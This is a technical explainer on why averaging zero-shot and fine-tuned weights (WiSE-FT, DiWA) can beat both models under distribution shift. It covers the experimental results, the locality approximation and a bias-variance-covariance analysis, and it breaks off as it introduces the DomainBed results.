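# Why averages of zero-shot and fine-tuned weights can beat both models under distribution shift

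## What happens between the zero-shot and the fine-tuned weights

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Averaging two networks of the same design, weight by weight, produces a third. The third is usually useless because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. If the two networks started from separate random weights, their average typically does no better than guessing. But if a large model can already do some task and is trained further on examples of that task, averaging its weights from before and after this training produces a working model. On data unlike the new training examples, the averaged model is sometimes more accurate than either of the two it came from, and researchers do not agree on why.

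Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model gains broad abilities from a large, general dataset. Most of the relevant experiments use CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (Radford, Kim et al., 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). CLIP's image encoder and text encoder each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. A batch of N pairs has N² possible combinations of an image and a text. Training makes the embeddings more similar in the N true pairs and less similar in the N² − N false ones.

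This training uses no fixed list of categories, but the resulting model can classify images using any list. Each category's name goes into a short caption ("a photo of a lemon"), the text encoder turns each caption into an embedding, and the model assigns a new image to the category whose caption embedding is most similar to the image's own. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the task. The standard test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories with 1.28 million labelled training images. The best CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet without using any of those training images, matching the original ResNet-50 network, which had trained on all of them. The pretrained model used this way is the zero-shot model, and θ0 stands for its weights.

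Fine-tuning is further training on labelled examples of the task, which produces the fine-tuned model, with weights θ1. Reference data come from the same distribution as the fine-tuning examples, and shifted data come from a related but different one. For example, if the fine-tuning examples are photographs of objects such as lemons, pencil sketches of the same objects are shifted data.

Zero-shot CLIP has high effective robustness, meaning that its accuracy on shifted data is higher than its accuracy on reference data would predict. Radford and colleagues found that adapting the model reduces this advantage. When they fitted a new final classifier to ImageNet on top of CLIP's image features, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%. Average accuracy on seven shifted test sets fell slightly, with losses of 4.7 points on artistic renditions and 3.8 on ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects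 in varied scenes. They could not say with confidence whether the ImageNet gain came from spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in one dataset and fail elsewhere.

### The WiSE-FT experiment

So a practitioner seemed to face a choice between the broad model and the specialised one. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed mixing the two. Their method, WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning), has two steps. Fine-tune as usual, then run the network with the weights

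(1−α)θ0 + αθ1

where α, the mixing coefficient, is the share of the fine-tuned weights. At α = 0 this is the zero-shot model and at α = 1 the fine-tuned one. The models in between make up the interpolation path. Each of them is a single network, so a mixture costs no more to run than either endpoint, and trying another α takes an evaluation but no new training.

An image classifier needs a final layer, the head, that turns an image's embedding into a score for each category. Zero-shot CLIP's head consists of the embeddings of the category captions, which Wortsman and colleagues averaged over 80 phrasings. They started fine-tuning from that same head, so every weight in θ1 has a counterpart in θ0, as the path between them requires. A pretrained model with no zero-shot ability would need a new head for the task, and there would be no working classifier at α = 0 to mix with.

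In the main experiment they fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14@336px, the strongest CLIP model, on ImageNet. They adjusted the whole image encoder along with the head, for ten passes through the data. ImageNet's own test images served as reference data. For shifted data they used five other test sets that share ImageNet categories:

- ImageNet-V2, a later attempt to reproduce the ImageNet test set
- ImageNet-R, renditions such as paintings and sculptures
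- ImageNet Sketch, which consists of sketches
- ObjectNet
- ImageNet-A, natural images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified

The table gives accuracy in percent. Its last two columns are arithmetic on the first three.

| Test set | Zero-shot (α = 0) | Fine-tuned (α = 1) | Mixture (α = 0.5) | Midpoint of the two endpoints | Mixture minus better endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (reference) | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 | 81.4 | +0.6 |
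| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 | 73.7 | +2.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 | 84.4 | +0.4 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 | 59.4 | +3.8 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 | 66.2 | +2.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 | 71.6 | +2.2 |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | 73.4 | 68.6 | 76.9 | 71.0 | +3.5 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.6 points but lowered average accuracy on the five shifted sets by 4.8, with the largest drop, over 12 points, on ImageNet-A. An equal average of the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights beats both models on ImageNet and on each of the shifted sets. ImageNet-V2 is the only shifted set where the fine-tuned model beat the zero-shot model. The average's lead on ImageNet-R is small, though a mixture of the same weights at α = 0.2 reaches 90.3% there.

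Wortsman and colleagues tried 21 values of α in steps of 0.05, and every mixture from 0.05 through 0.75, not just 0.5, averaged above the zero-shot model on the shifted sets. They also report results for an "optimal" α chosen using the test scores, which slightly overstates the method's performance (77.4 instead of 76.9 on the shifted average).

When Wortsman and colleagues tried lower learning rates, fewer passes through the data and early stopping on a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16, the resulting models all did worse on shifted data than mixtures with the same ImageNet accuracy. This is evidence that a mixture is not simply a model with less fine-tuning. In the same experiments, two learning rates that differed tenfold gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart but accuracies on shifted data as much as 8 points apart. The size of a mixture's lead over the fine-tuned model therefore depends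 partly on how harsh the fine-tuning was, which less easily explains its lead over the zero-shot model.

### Above the line, or above both endpoints

Two claims about these results often run together. Wortsman and colleagues stated them separately, as Observations 1 and 2.

Observation 1 is that, for every α between 0 and 1,

accuracy at (1−α)θ0 + αθ1 ≥ (1−α) × accuracy at θ0 + α × accuracy at θ1.

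When accuracy is plotted against α, the curve never falls below the straight line between its two endpoints. The line is a sensible baseline because it can be reached without mixing weights, by using the fine-tuned model for each image with probability α and the zero-shot model otherwise. For average accuracy under distribution shift, the line's midpoint is 71.0, and the mixture scores 5.9 points higher.

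The data show an interior peak, meaning that some α strictly between 0 and 1 gives higher accuracy than both endpoints. This is stronger than Observation 2, which says only that some α is at least as accurate as the better endpoint and is therefore always satisfied by α = 0 or α = 1.

The curve can lie above the line and still rise all the way from the worse endpoint to the better one, in which case no mixture beats both models. Even when the curve peaks between the endpoints, a given mixture may score below the better model. With BASIC-L, another image-text model in the study, the mixture at α = 0.5 averages 83.4 on the shifted sets, which is well above the line's midpoint of 80.2 but below the zero-shot model's 84.1.

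At α = 0.5, the mixture's lead over the better endpoint equals its height above the line between the endpoints minus half the gap between them. On ImageNet-R, the height is 5.0 points and half the gap is 4.6, so the lead is 0.4 points. On ImageNet Sketch, the height is 5.3 and half the gap is only 1.5, so the lead is 3.8. The height stays between roughly 5 and 8 points across all six test sets in the table, so much of the variation in the last column comes from the gap between the endpoints.

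The only real puzzle is why accuracy peaks between the two models. Accuracy also stays high along the path between them, which is surprising for a nonlinear network but fits a known pattern. Networks that share part of their training are often joined by a straight line of low error, a property called linear mode connectivity. Nor does an average need special explanation if its accuracy falls between those of the two models. To beat both, it must correct more of the better model's errors than it introduces, and nothing in its construction obviously ensures that.

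Wortsman and colleagues acknowledge that others had already seen performance peak between two endpoints. Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues had conjectured that interpolation lands nearer the centre of the basin, the low-error region that contains both endpoints. In WiSE-FT, however, the endpoints have trained on different data, and the gain is largest on data that neither stage of training targeted. Wortsman and colleagues left the cause open, including how error on reference data relates to error on shifted data along the path. Two years later, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) still described the mechanism as unclear in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, then proposed their own.

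### How general the effect is

Models other than CLIP also peak between the two endpoints. BASIC-L peaks at small values of α, where its average on the shifted datasets reaches 85.0. ALIGN, an image-text model with different pretraining data, scores 74.6 zero-shot, 75.0 fine-tuned and 78.4 at α = 0.5. A vision transformer pretrained on the labelled image collection JFT-300M, without captions, scores 65.3 zero-shot, 69.8 fine-tuned and 72.1 with averaged weights.

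Results on six further shifts are more mixed. The mixture at α = 0.5 beats both endpoints on two remakes of the CIFAR-10 image benchmark and on two tasks with a geographic shift, one using satellite images and the other wildlife photographs. On the wildlife task, the zero-shot model scores 15.5, the fine-tuned model 39.9 and the mixture 46.1 (on F1, a measure that balances missed animals against false identifications), so the mixture can beat both endpoints even when one is weak. On two sets of video frames, for which Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned only the head, this mixture does worse than the zero-shot model. On one of them, YTBB-Robust, it improves on the fine-tuned model by 23.2 points, the largest gain of the six, but this recovers only part of what fine-tuning lost, since the mixture reaches 89.7 and the zero-shot model 95.8. Choosing α on the test set raises the mixture to 96.0,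 slightly above the zero-shot model.

Later work often reports recovery of this kind. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model was fine-tuned to recognise one set of bird species. Mixing at α = 0.5 raised one of its scores on held-out birds from 71.6 to 82.3, closer to the pretrained level, with no loss on the target species. *OPDArena* (2026) found that moving a language model back toward its base model can keep much of the gain on the trained task while recovering accuracy on others. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) describes the WiSE-FT path as a trade-off between reference and shifted accuracy, whereas *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) says the method improves shifted accuracy without lowering reference accuracy. All of these descriptions could be true even if no mixture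 beat both endpoints on the same data.

Sometimes there is no useful peak in the middle of the path. According to *Edit at your own risk* (2023), accuracy on the fine-tuning task usually rises steadily with α while accuracy on the original task steadily falls. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) applied WiSE-FT to a model from a different fine-tuning procedure and found that middle values of α were no longer close to the best. The suggested reason is that the new procedure may have moved the weights out of the basin that ordinary fine-tuning stays in. The accuracy curve has a different shape when neither network was trained from the other. In *BUMP* (2026), Kiss, Muntag and colleagues interpolated between networks after reordering the neurons of one to match the other's. Accuracy rose briefly near each end and then dropped toward the midpoint, where the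 CLIP mixtures do well.

Shared ancestry and a short distance between the weights thus seem to matter, and the simplest explanation depends on both. If θ0 and θ1 are close enough that the network is nearly linear in its weights between them, a condition called locality, then averaging the weights amounts to averaging the two models' predictions, which is a long-established way to improve accuracy. In a second explanation, which splits expected error into bias, variance and covariance, averaging helps by removing part of the variation between training runs. Lin and colleagues argue instead that the two models rely on different spurious features, cues whose link to the label can break on new data, so their errors partly cancel. Averaging may also act as shrinkage, in which moving a noisy estimate (the fine-tuned weights) part of the way back to a prior guess (the zero-shot weights) reduces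 its error. Finally, fine-tuning can leave a model far too confident in its wrong answers on shifted data, and averaging may help by correcting that.

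## When averaging weights amounts to averaging predictions

Most explanations of WiSE-FT treat the network with averaged weights as if it averaged the predictions of the networks it came from, so that mistakes the networks do not share partly cancel. But running one network with averaged weights is a different computation from running two networks and averaging their outputs, so the substitution needs a justification of its own. (The outputs here are the scores that a classifier gives each category, before a last step turns them into probabilities.)

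### When only the final layer changes

In one case the two computations are identical. An image classifier's head is linear: it multiplies the image's embedding g(x) by a matrix of weights W to get the scores. If fine-tuning changes only the head, from W0 to W1, both models produce the same embedding, and

g(x)ᵀ[(1−α)W0 + αW1] = (1−α)g(x)ᵀW0 + αg(x)ᵀW1.

The left side averages weights and the right side averages predictions.

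Wortsman and colleagues ran this version of WiSE-FT on the same large CLIP model as their main experiment. Averaged over the five shifted test sets, the zero-shot model scored 73.4, the model with a fine-tuned head 72.6 and the equal mixture 75.9. The mixture beat both models on all five sets, by 0.5 points on ImageNet-V2 and up to 2.1 on ImageNet Sketch. Averaging predictions can therefore be enough to beat both models on shifted data, without relying on any special property of nonlinear networks.

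Averaging predictions may not account for the whole effect. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the entire network, the equal mixture beat the better of the two original models by 3.5 points on average across the shifted datasets, compared with 2.5 points when they fine-tuned only the head. On ImageNet itself, the best mixture of full networks beat the fine-tuned model by 0.9 points, and the best mixture of heads by only 0.1. Two full networks may differ in more useful ways than two heads do, or averaging their weights may do something that averaging their predictions does not.

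### The gap in a full network

For a full network the equality holds only approximately, and a short derivation gives the size of the error. Fix an input, let f(θ) be the score for one category, and write Δ = θ1 − θ0 for the change that fine-tuning made to the weights. A second-order Taylor expansion around θ0 gives the mixture's score:

f(θ0 + αΔ) ≈ f(θ0) + α∇fᵀΔ + ½α²ΔᵀHΔ

Here ∇f is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights, and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. Setting α = 1 gives the fine-tuned model's score, so the average of the two models' predictions is

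(1−α)f(θ0) + αf(θ1) ≈ f(θ0) + α∇fᵀΔ + ½αΔᵀHΔ.

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

mixture's score − averaged predictions ≈ −½α(1−α)ΔᵀHΔ.

H is a large matrix, but ΔᵀHΔ is a single number that measures how sharply the score bends along the straight line from θ0 to θ1. The gap is zero at both endpoints and largest at α = 0.5, where it equals one eighth of that number. If the score's curvature along this line stays the same, doubling the distance between θ0 and θ1 quadruples the gap. The gap can be positive or negative, and it changes the model's answer only if it differs enough between categories to give a different category the highest score.

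The approximation is useful because the gradient term cancels. When Δ is small, this term accounts for most of the disagreement between the two models, since f(θ1) − f(θ0) ≈ ∇fᵀΔ. As the weights move closer together, the disagreement shrinks in proportion to the distance between them, while the gap between averaging weights and averaging predictions shrinks in proportion to the square of that distance. So there can be a range of distances at which the models still disagree enough to be worth combining, but averaging their weights gives nearly the same result as averaging their predictions.

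Locality requires the models' weights to be close, but models with similar predictions can have weights that are far apart. In a toy network with two weights, u and v, and output uvx, the weights (1, 1) and (1.2, 1.2) give outputs of 1 and 1.44 at x = 1, with a mean of 1.22. The averaged weights (1.1, 1.1) give 1.21, close to that mean. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give the same output for every input, but their average is (0, 0), which always gives zero. Large networks have the same problem. Reordering a network's hidden neurons, along with their connections, leaves its output unchanged, so two networks that learned similar functions from separate random starts may have their neurons arranged too differently for weight averaging to work.

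### Lemma 1 and the shared start

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give a general version of this result as their Lemma 1. Take M sets of weights w1, …, wM with average w̄, and let r be the largest distance from any of them to w̄. Then, for every input,

f(w̄) = (1/M)[f(w1) + … + f(wM)] + O(r²),

and the same holds for the loss. The proof expands each network's output around w̄. The first-order term for network m is ∇f(w̄)ᵀ(wm − w̄). Deviations from an average sum to zero, so these terms cancel and only terms of order r² remain. The lemma covers equal averages, but the cancellation also works for any mixture of θ0 and θ1. Their deviations from the mixture are −αΔ and (1−α)Δ, which sum to zero when given their shares of 1−α and α.

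Ramé and colleagues start from the lemma to decompose error into bias, variance and covariance. The lemma gives the rate at which the approximation error shrinks as the weights get closer together, but not its size at any particular distance. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether real fine-tuned networks are close enough for the approximation to hold.

The two endpoints are likely to be close when they share a pretrained start. Fine-tuning moves the weights in small steps from θ0, so a run ends no further from θ0 than the sum of its step lengths, and two runs end no further apart than the sum of their distances from θ0. In WiSE-FT, one endpoint is θ0 itself, so Δ is the displacement of a single run. Short runs from the same start also tend to leave the neurons in their original arrangement, which avoids the failure in the toy example.

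### Tests of the approximation

Ramé and colleagues tested the approximation on OfficeHome, which contains images of everyday objects in four styles. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, gave it a new head, and fine-tuned it many times on the clip art, product images and photographs. They measured accuracy on the fourth style, art. The table compares averages of 20 runs, and its last column is the difference between the two before it.

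| Set-up | Weight average | Prediction average | Weight minus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same starting head, mild hyperparameters | 67.3 | 66.1 | +1.2 |
| Different starting heads, mild hyperparameters | 65.0 | 67.5 | −2.5 |
| Same starting head, extreme hyperparameters | 56.6 | 64.3 | −7.7 |

With mild settings, a single model chosen by its validation accuracy scored 62.9. When the models also shared a starting point, averaging their weights and averaging their predictions both beat that score and gave similar results, as the lemma would suggest.

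When each run started with its own random head, the models became more diverse, which raised the prediction average by 1.4 points, but the weight average fell by 2.3. Averaging heads is exact when the embedding is fixed, but the score is a product of embedding and head, and here both change. Even if the embeddings averaged perfectly, the scores from an equal weight average of two models would differ from the average of their scores by −¼(g1 − g2)ᵀ(W1 − W2), which can be large when the heads are very different. WiSE-FT largely avoids this because fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot head.

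The extreme settings allowed learning rates up to about 3 × 10⁻⁴, roughly six times the mild maximum. Some of the resulting models were poor, so even the prediction average fell. The 7.7-point gap between the weight average and the prediction average is therefore a better measure of the failed approximation than the full drop from 67.3. Ramé and colleagues also tested pairs of models and found that weight averaging stopped matching prediction averaging when the two learning rates were too far apart.

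The 1.2-point lead in the first row also needs explaining. If weight averaging only approximated prediction averaging with less compute, it should not consistently do better, yet Ramé and colleagues saw a small, consistent advantage on OfficeHome and similar or better performance on a second dataset. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, found a related pattern with 72 fine-tuned versions of a small CLIP model. Averaging all the weights gave higher accuracy than averaging the outputs on the five shifted sets (51.45% against 50.77%), but lower accuracy on ImageNet (79.97% against 81.19%). Lin and colleagues trace differences of this kind to features that the models share.

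The *Model soups* analysis also relates the difference to the shape of the loss. With scores rescaled for calibration, Wortsman and colleagues derived

loss of the weight average − loss of the prediction average ≈ ½α(1−α)(−L″ + V).

L″ is the second derivative of the weight average's loss with respect to α. V measures how unevenly the two models' scores differ across the categories to which the weight average gives substantial probability. If the loss curves upward along the path, as it would in a basin, the first term favours averaging weights. V is never negative, so it can only favour averaging predictions, and it is small if the models are similar or the weight average is confident. When the highest learning rate was excluded, the formula's predictions correlated strongly with the measured differences and generally had the right sign. The formula predicts which kind of averaging has the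 lower loss, but not whether either beats both endpoints.

Those experiments average fine-tuned models with one another, whereas WiSE-FT averages a fine-tuned model with the zero-shot model it started from. Wortsman and colleagues compared weight averaging with prediction averaging for this pair after fine-tuning the full network. Both gave a favourable trade-off between accuracy on the reference distribution and accuracy under shift, although prediction averaging took twice the computation. This is the most direct support for the premise when the models being averaged are a zero-shot model and its fine-tuned version.

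Locality may also explain why mixing helped so little after a different fine-tuning procedure. In *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*, Xiao and colleagues replaced parts of the training images, often the main object, with patches from other images. They trained the model to classify the original images and to reproduce the pretrained model's features on the altered ones. With a small CLIP model, this gave a shifted average of 53.1, compared with 48.7 for the zero-shot model, 44.2 for ordinary fine-tuning, and 52.4 for an equal mix of the zero-shot and ordinary fine-tuned weights. But when they mixed their own fine-tuned weights with the zero-shot weights, shifted accuracy improved only for α close to 1, and ImageNet accuracy fell.

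Xiao and colleagues suggest that those weights left the shared basin, which would mean that locality failed. Alternatively, the two networks may make more of the same mistakes, because the training rewards the model for reproducing the pretrained model's features, and averaging them would then help less. Averaging the two networks' outputs would help separate these explanations. If the output average also gained little, the cause would be the similarity of the networks rather than the distance between their weights.

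### Locality permits a gain but does not create one

Two identical models satisfy locality perfectly, since Δ = 0 and the gap is zero, but their average is the same model, so averaging gains nothing. Ramé and colleagues likewise note that averaging brings no benefit if all the models make the same predictions. In the WiSE-FT study, Wortsman and colleagues wanted a baseline for diversity, but two heads fine-tuned on the same data came out nearly the same, so the researchers trained each head on a different half of ImageNet.

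Linear mode connectivity is also too weak to explain a peak. It requires only that the loss barrier between two networks be close to zero, where the barrier is the most by which the loss on the straight path between them exceeds the average loss of the endpoints. This limits how bad the models on the path can be, but none of them has to be better than the endpoints.

Loss can change smoothly between two models and still be lowest at one of them. Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking at the Right Size*, interpolated between base language models and versions with further training for instructions or reasoning, and found no sharp loss barrier. On the Pile, a large collection of text of the kind used in pretraining, the loss rose toward the further-trained end. Even a convex error curve does not guarantee that an average beats both models, because its minimum can be at an endpoint,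 as *Model soups* points out.

The averaging explanation therefore requires that the models' weights be close enough to average and that their errors differ in a useful way. Close weights do not guarantee useful differences in the errors.

### Peaks where the approximation fails

Kiss and colleagues found brief interior peaks between networks that violate locality, even though accuracy between these networks drops toward the midpoint. This suggests that prediction averaging is not the only source of such peaks. They trained 100 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and grouped them into 50 pairs. The effect was strongest in networks 16 times the standard width, where going 10% of the way toward the reordered partner raised test accuracy by an average of 0.18 points, from about 95%. Accuracy rose near both ends of the path, including the more accurate one.

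The gain depended on the direction of the step. Without the reordering, the same step lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, and a step in a random direction left it almost unchanged.

The factor α(1−α) in the gap formula makes the gap between weight averaging and prediction averaging small near the endpoints, but the other model also contributes little to the average prediction there. Near α = 0, prediction averaging changes the score by α[f(θ1) − f(θ0)], while the gap is about −½αΔᵀHΔ. Both are proportional to α, so reducing α does not shrink the gap relative to the change that weight averaging is meant to reproduce, and only a smaller Δ would.

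Kiss and colleagues' measurements fit this. Near the endpoints, mixing weights changed the scores in a substantially different direction from mixing predictions. Mixing predictions also raised accuracy more. On held-out test images, fully trained single networks scored about 94.95%, the best weight mixture 95.16% and the best prediction mixture 95.79%.

Kiss and colleagues also checked whether the gain came from what the second network in each pair had learned. A weight mixture close to the first network corrected about 60 of that network's mistakes on the 10,000 test images. The second network classified about 41 of these images correctly, and an unrelated third network about 39. We would expect a clearer difference if the mixture were reproducing the second network's predictions. They suggest that moving toward another trained network acts as an informed kind of regularisation, which sharpens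 the first network's decisions without passing on the second network's answers.

An interior peak therefore isn't enough to show that a mixture is averaging predictions. This weakens one argument for the averaging account of WiSE-FT but doesn't refute the account. Kiss and colleagues used ordinary test data with no distribution shift, their networks shared no pretrained start, and their gains were far smaller than the CLIP mixture's 3.5 points on shifted data. It is unknown whether the mechanism they found contributes to that larger gain.

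## Bias, variance and covariance in averages of many fine-tuned models

If averaging weights amounts to averaging predictions, the benefit should depend on how correlated the models' errors are. Ramé and colleagues derive a formula for this in a setting slightly different from WiSE-FT. In their setting, many models start from the same pretrained weights, go through the same kind of fine-tuning, and are averaged equally. The formula implies that averaging should help with some kinds of distribution shift and not with others.

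### The decomposition

Take an input x with correct answer y, and treat both y and the model's prediction f as single numbers. Fine-tuning is partly random, since the training examples, the order of the batches and the hyperparameters can differ from run to run, so f differs too. Let f̄ be the average prediction over all the runs that could have happened, and let d = f − f̄ be one run's deviation from it. That run's error is y − f = (y − f̄) − d. Deviations average to zero, so squaring the error and averaging over runs removes the cross term:

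expected error of one model = (y − f̄)² + E[d²] = bias² + variance.

If we average the predictions of M runs, the error becomes (y − f̄) − (d1 + … + dM)/M. Its expected square is bias² plus 1/M² times the sum of E[dm dn] over all M² choices of m and n. In M of those terms m and n are the same run, and each term equals the variance. In the other M(M−1) terms they are different runs, and each term equals the covariance. Therefore

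expected error of the average = bias² + variance/M + (M−1)/M × covariance + O(Δ̄²).

The first three terms come from older work on ensembles by Ueda and Nakano. Ramé and colleagues added the last one, the locality term, which comes from Lemma 1 and accounts for averaging weights instead of predictions. Δ̄² is the expected squared distance between the averaged weights and those of the individual model furthest from them.

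Suppose bias² is 0.10, variance 0.20 and covariance 0.05, and ignore the locality term. One model has an expected error of 0.30. Two averaged models have 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.025 = 0.225, and twenty have 0.1575. The limit for very many models is 0.15, the sum of bias² and covariance. The formula is easier to read when rearranged as

bias² + covariance + (variance − covariance)/M,

because only the last part shrinks as M grows. With twenty models, nearly all of that part has gone. Adding forty more would lower the error by only 0.005, whereas runs with uncorrelated deviations would bring it down to 0.11.

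When all the runs come from the same training procedure, covariance cannot exceed variance, so under locality the average should be at least as good as a typical member, though it may not beat the best one. This derivation doesn't cover averaging a zero-shot model with its fine-tuned version, because the two are not draws from the same training procedure.

### Two kinds of shift

Ramé and colleagues connect the bias and variance terms to a distinction from Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*. Ye and colleagues consider features z of an image that do not determine its label, such as colour or background. Let p be the distribution of the training data and q that of the test data. Some values of z occur in only one of the two distributions (call this set S), and others occur in both (T). Then

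diversity shift = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

correlation shift = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz.

Diversity shift and correlation shift both lie between 0 and 1. Diversity shift measures how much of the data has features that the other distribution lacks, as when a model trained on photographs is tested on sketches. Correlation shift measures how much the link between shared features and labels changes. The square root in its formula gives little weight to features that are rare in either distribution.

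Ye and colleagues estimated diversity shift and correlation shift by training a network to tell which distribution an image came from, then comparing the features it learned. For PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven categories, they estimated a diversity shift of 0.81 and a correlation shift of 0.00. For ColoredMNIST, where the link between a handwritten digit's colour and its label reverses at test time, they estimated a diversity shift of 0.00 and a correlation shift of 0.55.

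**Bias.** Proposition 2 of Ramé and colleagues concerns the bias on shifted data. Write f_S for the correct labelling on the reference data and f_T for the correct labelling on the shifted data. On inputs that occur in both, the error of the average model splits as

f_T − f̄ = (f_T − f_S) + (f_S − f̄).

If the models fit the reference data well, the second bracket is close to zero and only the change in labelling remains. On inputs outside the training support, the training data don't determine the correct output. So bias² is approximately the squared change in labelling over the shared inputs, plus a "support mismatch" term for the other inputs. Averaging more runs removes neither term, because both are errors of f̄ itself.

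The second term complicates this explanation because diversity shift, in Ye and colleagues' formula, also consists of inputs with unfamiliar features. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) likewise defines diversity shift by test data from a region that training did not cover. Ramé and colleagues define it more broadly, as any change in how often inputs occur, and link it to variance. But a shift toward wholly new inputs can also raise the bias, and averaging would not fix that increase. Ramé and colleagues suggest that pretraining can help by giving the reference and shifted data overlapping features even when the images look different.

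**Variance.** Proposition 3 uses a simplified model of a network, the neural tangent kernel. The kernel K(x, x′) is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output at two inputs, taken at the starting weights. It measures how much a small training step on x′ changes the prediction at x. In this model, predictions behave like a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model whose variance has a known formula. If different training inputs x1, …, xn have almost no similarity to one another and each has similarity λ to itself, the formula reduces to

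variance at x ≈ K(x, x) − (1/λ)[K(x, x1)² + … + K(x, xn)²].

Each training input similar to x slightly reduces the uncertainty in the prediction at x. If no training input is similar to x, nearly all of the initial uncertainty remains, so separate runs can make different predictions.

Averaged over the shifted inputs, this becomes

mean variance ≈ (n/2λ) MMD² + λ_T − (n/2λ) β_T.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two sets of inputs by comparing similarities within each set to similarities between the two sets. λ_T is the average similarity of a shifted input to itself, and β_T is the average squared similarity between different shifted inputs. Both depend only on the shifted inputs, so if those are fixed, the variance rises as the training inputs move further away. A test set with a larger MMD than another need not have a larger variance, because MMD² itself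 contains β_T, which cancels against the last term.

This formula does not use the labels. Ye and colleagues illustrated the effect of this, though with a general-purpose MMD. They measured an MMD of only 0.01 when they reversed the link between colour and label in ColoredMNIST, compared with 1.00 when they introduced a new colour instead.

### How far the assumptions hold

The two propositions rest on three main assumptions:

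- Small bias on the reference data: averaged over runs, the models' predictions are close to the correct labels there.
- The kernel regime: the network is so wide that its kernel stays fixed during training, which makes it effectively linear in its weights.
- Weakly interacting samples: all training inputs have the same similarity to themselves and almost none to each other.

The first is reasonable for a large pretrained model with enough fine-tuning data. Ramé and colleagues note that it may fail for methods that start averaging before the model has fitted the data.

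The kernel regime is doubtful for a fully fine-tuned transformer, and even for the ResNet-50 in Ramé and colleagues' experiments. In an exactly linear network, weight averaging would match prediction averaging at any distance, but it failed to do so on OfficeHome with extreme hyperparameters. Mild fine-tuning comes closer to the assumption, but makes the variance harder to explain. Ramé and colleagues hold the training set and starting weights fixed, and attribute the Gaussian-process variance to the remaining randomness. Yet a linear model trained by plain gradient descent from fixed starting weights until it fits the data exactly makes the same predictions whatever the order of the batches. The variation between real runs must therefore come largely from factors the linear model leaves out, such as different hyperparameters, early stopping and nonlinearity.

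Weak interaction is probably the least realistic of the three. A pretrained encoder is useful largely because it represents two pictures of a lemon similarly, so a training step on one should affect the prediction for the other. The proof also inverts an n × n matrix of similarities by treating the off-diagonal entries as a small correction. For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, the correction is guaranteed to be small only if those entries are less than about a millionth of the diagonal ones. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks have blocks of similar examples, and sketch an upper bound for that case without a full proof.

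None of this affects the decomposition, which requires only squared error, locality, and runs produced by the same procedure. The claim that unfamiliar inputs make runs disagree is also plausible without the kernel model. But the exact variance formula is better read as an illustration than as a result about fine-tuned CLIP.

### Diversity and accuracy

Ramé and colleagues tested whether averaging helps more when the models' errors overlap less, again using OfficeHome with the art images held out. For each pair of models, they divided the number of errors that only one model made by the number that both made. The more diverse a group was on this measure, the more its weight average improved on the mean accuracy of its members. The relationship grew steeper as group size rose from two to nine, in line with the factor (M−1)/M on covariance, which rises from 1/2 to 8/9. They found the same pattern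 when they compared the models' internal features instead of their errors, and also on PACS.

They then compared checkpoints saved along one good run with the final models of 60 separate runs. They ranked each set by validation accuracy and averaged the top M. The two averages started level and both improved as M grew, but the average of separate runs improved more. Models from separate runs were also more diverse, as expected, since the runs differed in learning rate, dropout and batch order. Averaging models from separate runs is the basis of their method, DiWA (diverse weight averaging).

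Varying the training objective also helped. Ramé and colleagues included two other training methods among the 20 runs, one that blends images from different domains and one that aligns feature statistics across them. This raised the average's accuracy on the art images from 67.3 to 68.4. Averages of models trained with only one of those methods scored 67.8 and 67.7. With 20 models, these differences are comparable to the reported spread, but the mix also scored highest with 60 models (69.1, compared with at most 68.4 for any single method).

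Averaging seems to help less when the runs are more alike. In *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), averaging pairs of models that differed only in random seed raised accuracy by 0.4 points relative to the members, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to +0.9. Averaging four raised it by 0.3 points, with a wider interval. The test set had only 743 items, so the experiment could easily have missed a half-point gain. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) reports mixed results from averaging fine-tuned models that differed in one hyperparameter.

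Weight averaging also needs a shared start in language models. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), weight averages of language models pretrained separately performed close to chance, while weight averages of models that continued training from a shared pretrained start slightly beat prediction averaging.

### Results on DomainBed

DomainBed is a standard benchmark for this kind of generalisation. Each of its datasets has several domains, such as drawing styles or camera locations. Researchers train a model on all but one domain and test it on the remaining one. Besides PACS and OfficeHome, Ramé and colleagues used VLCS (photographs from several collections), TerraIncognita (wildlife photographs from different camera traps) and DomainNet (nearly 600,000 images in six styles).

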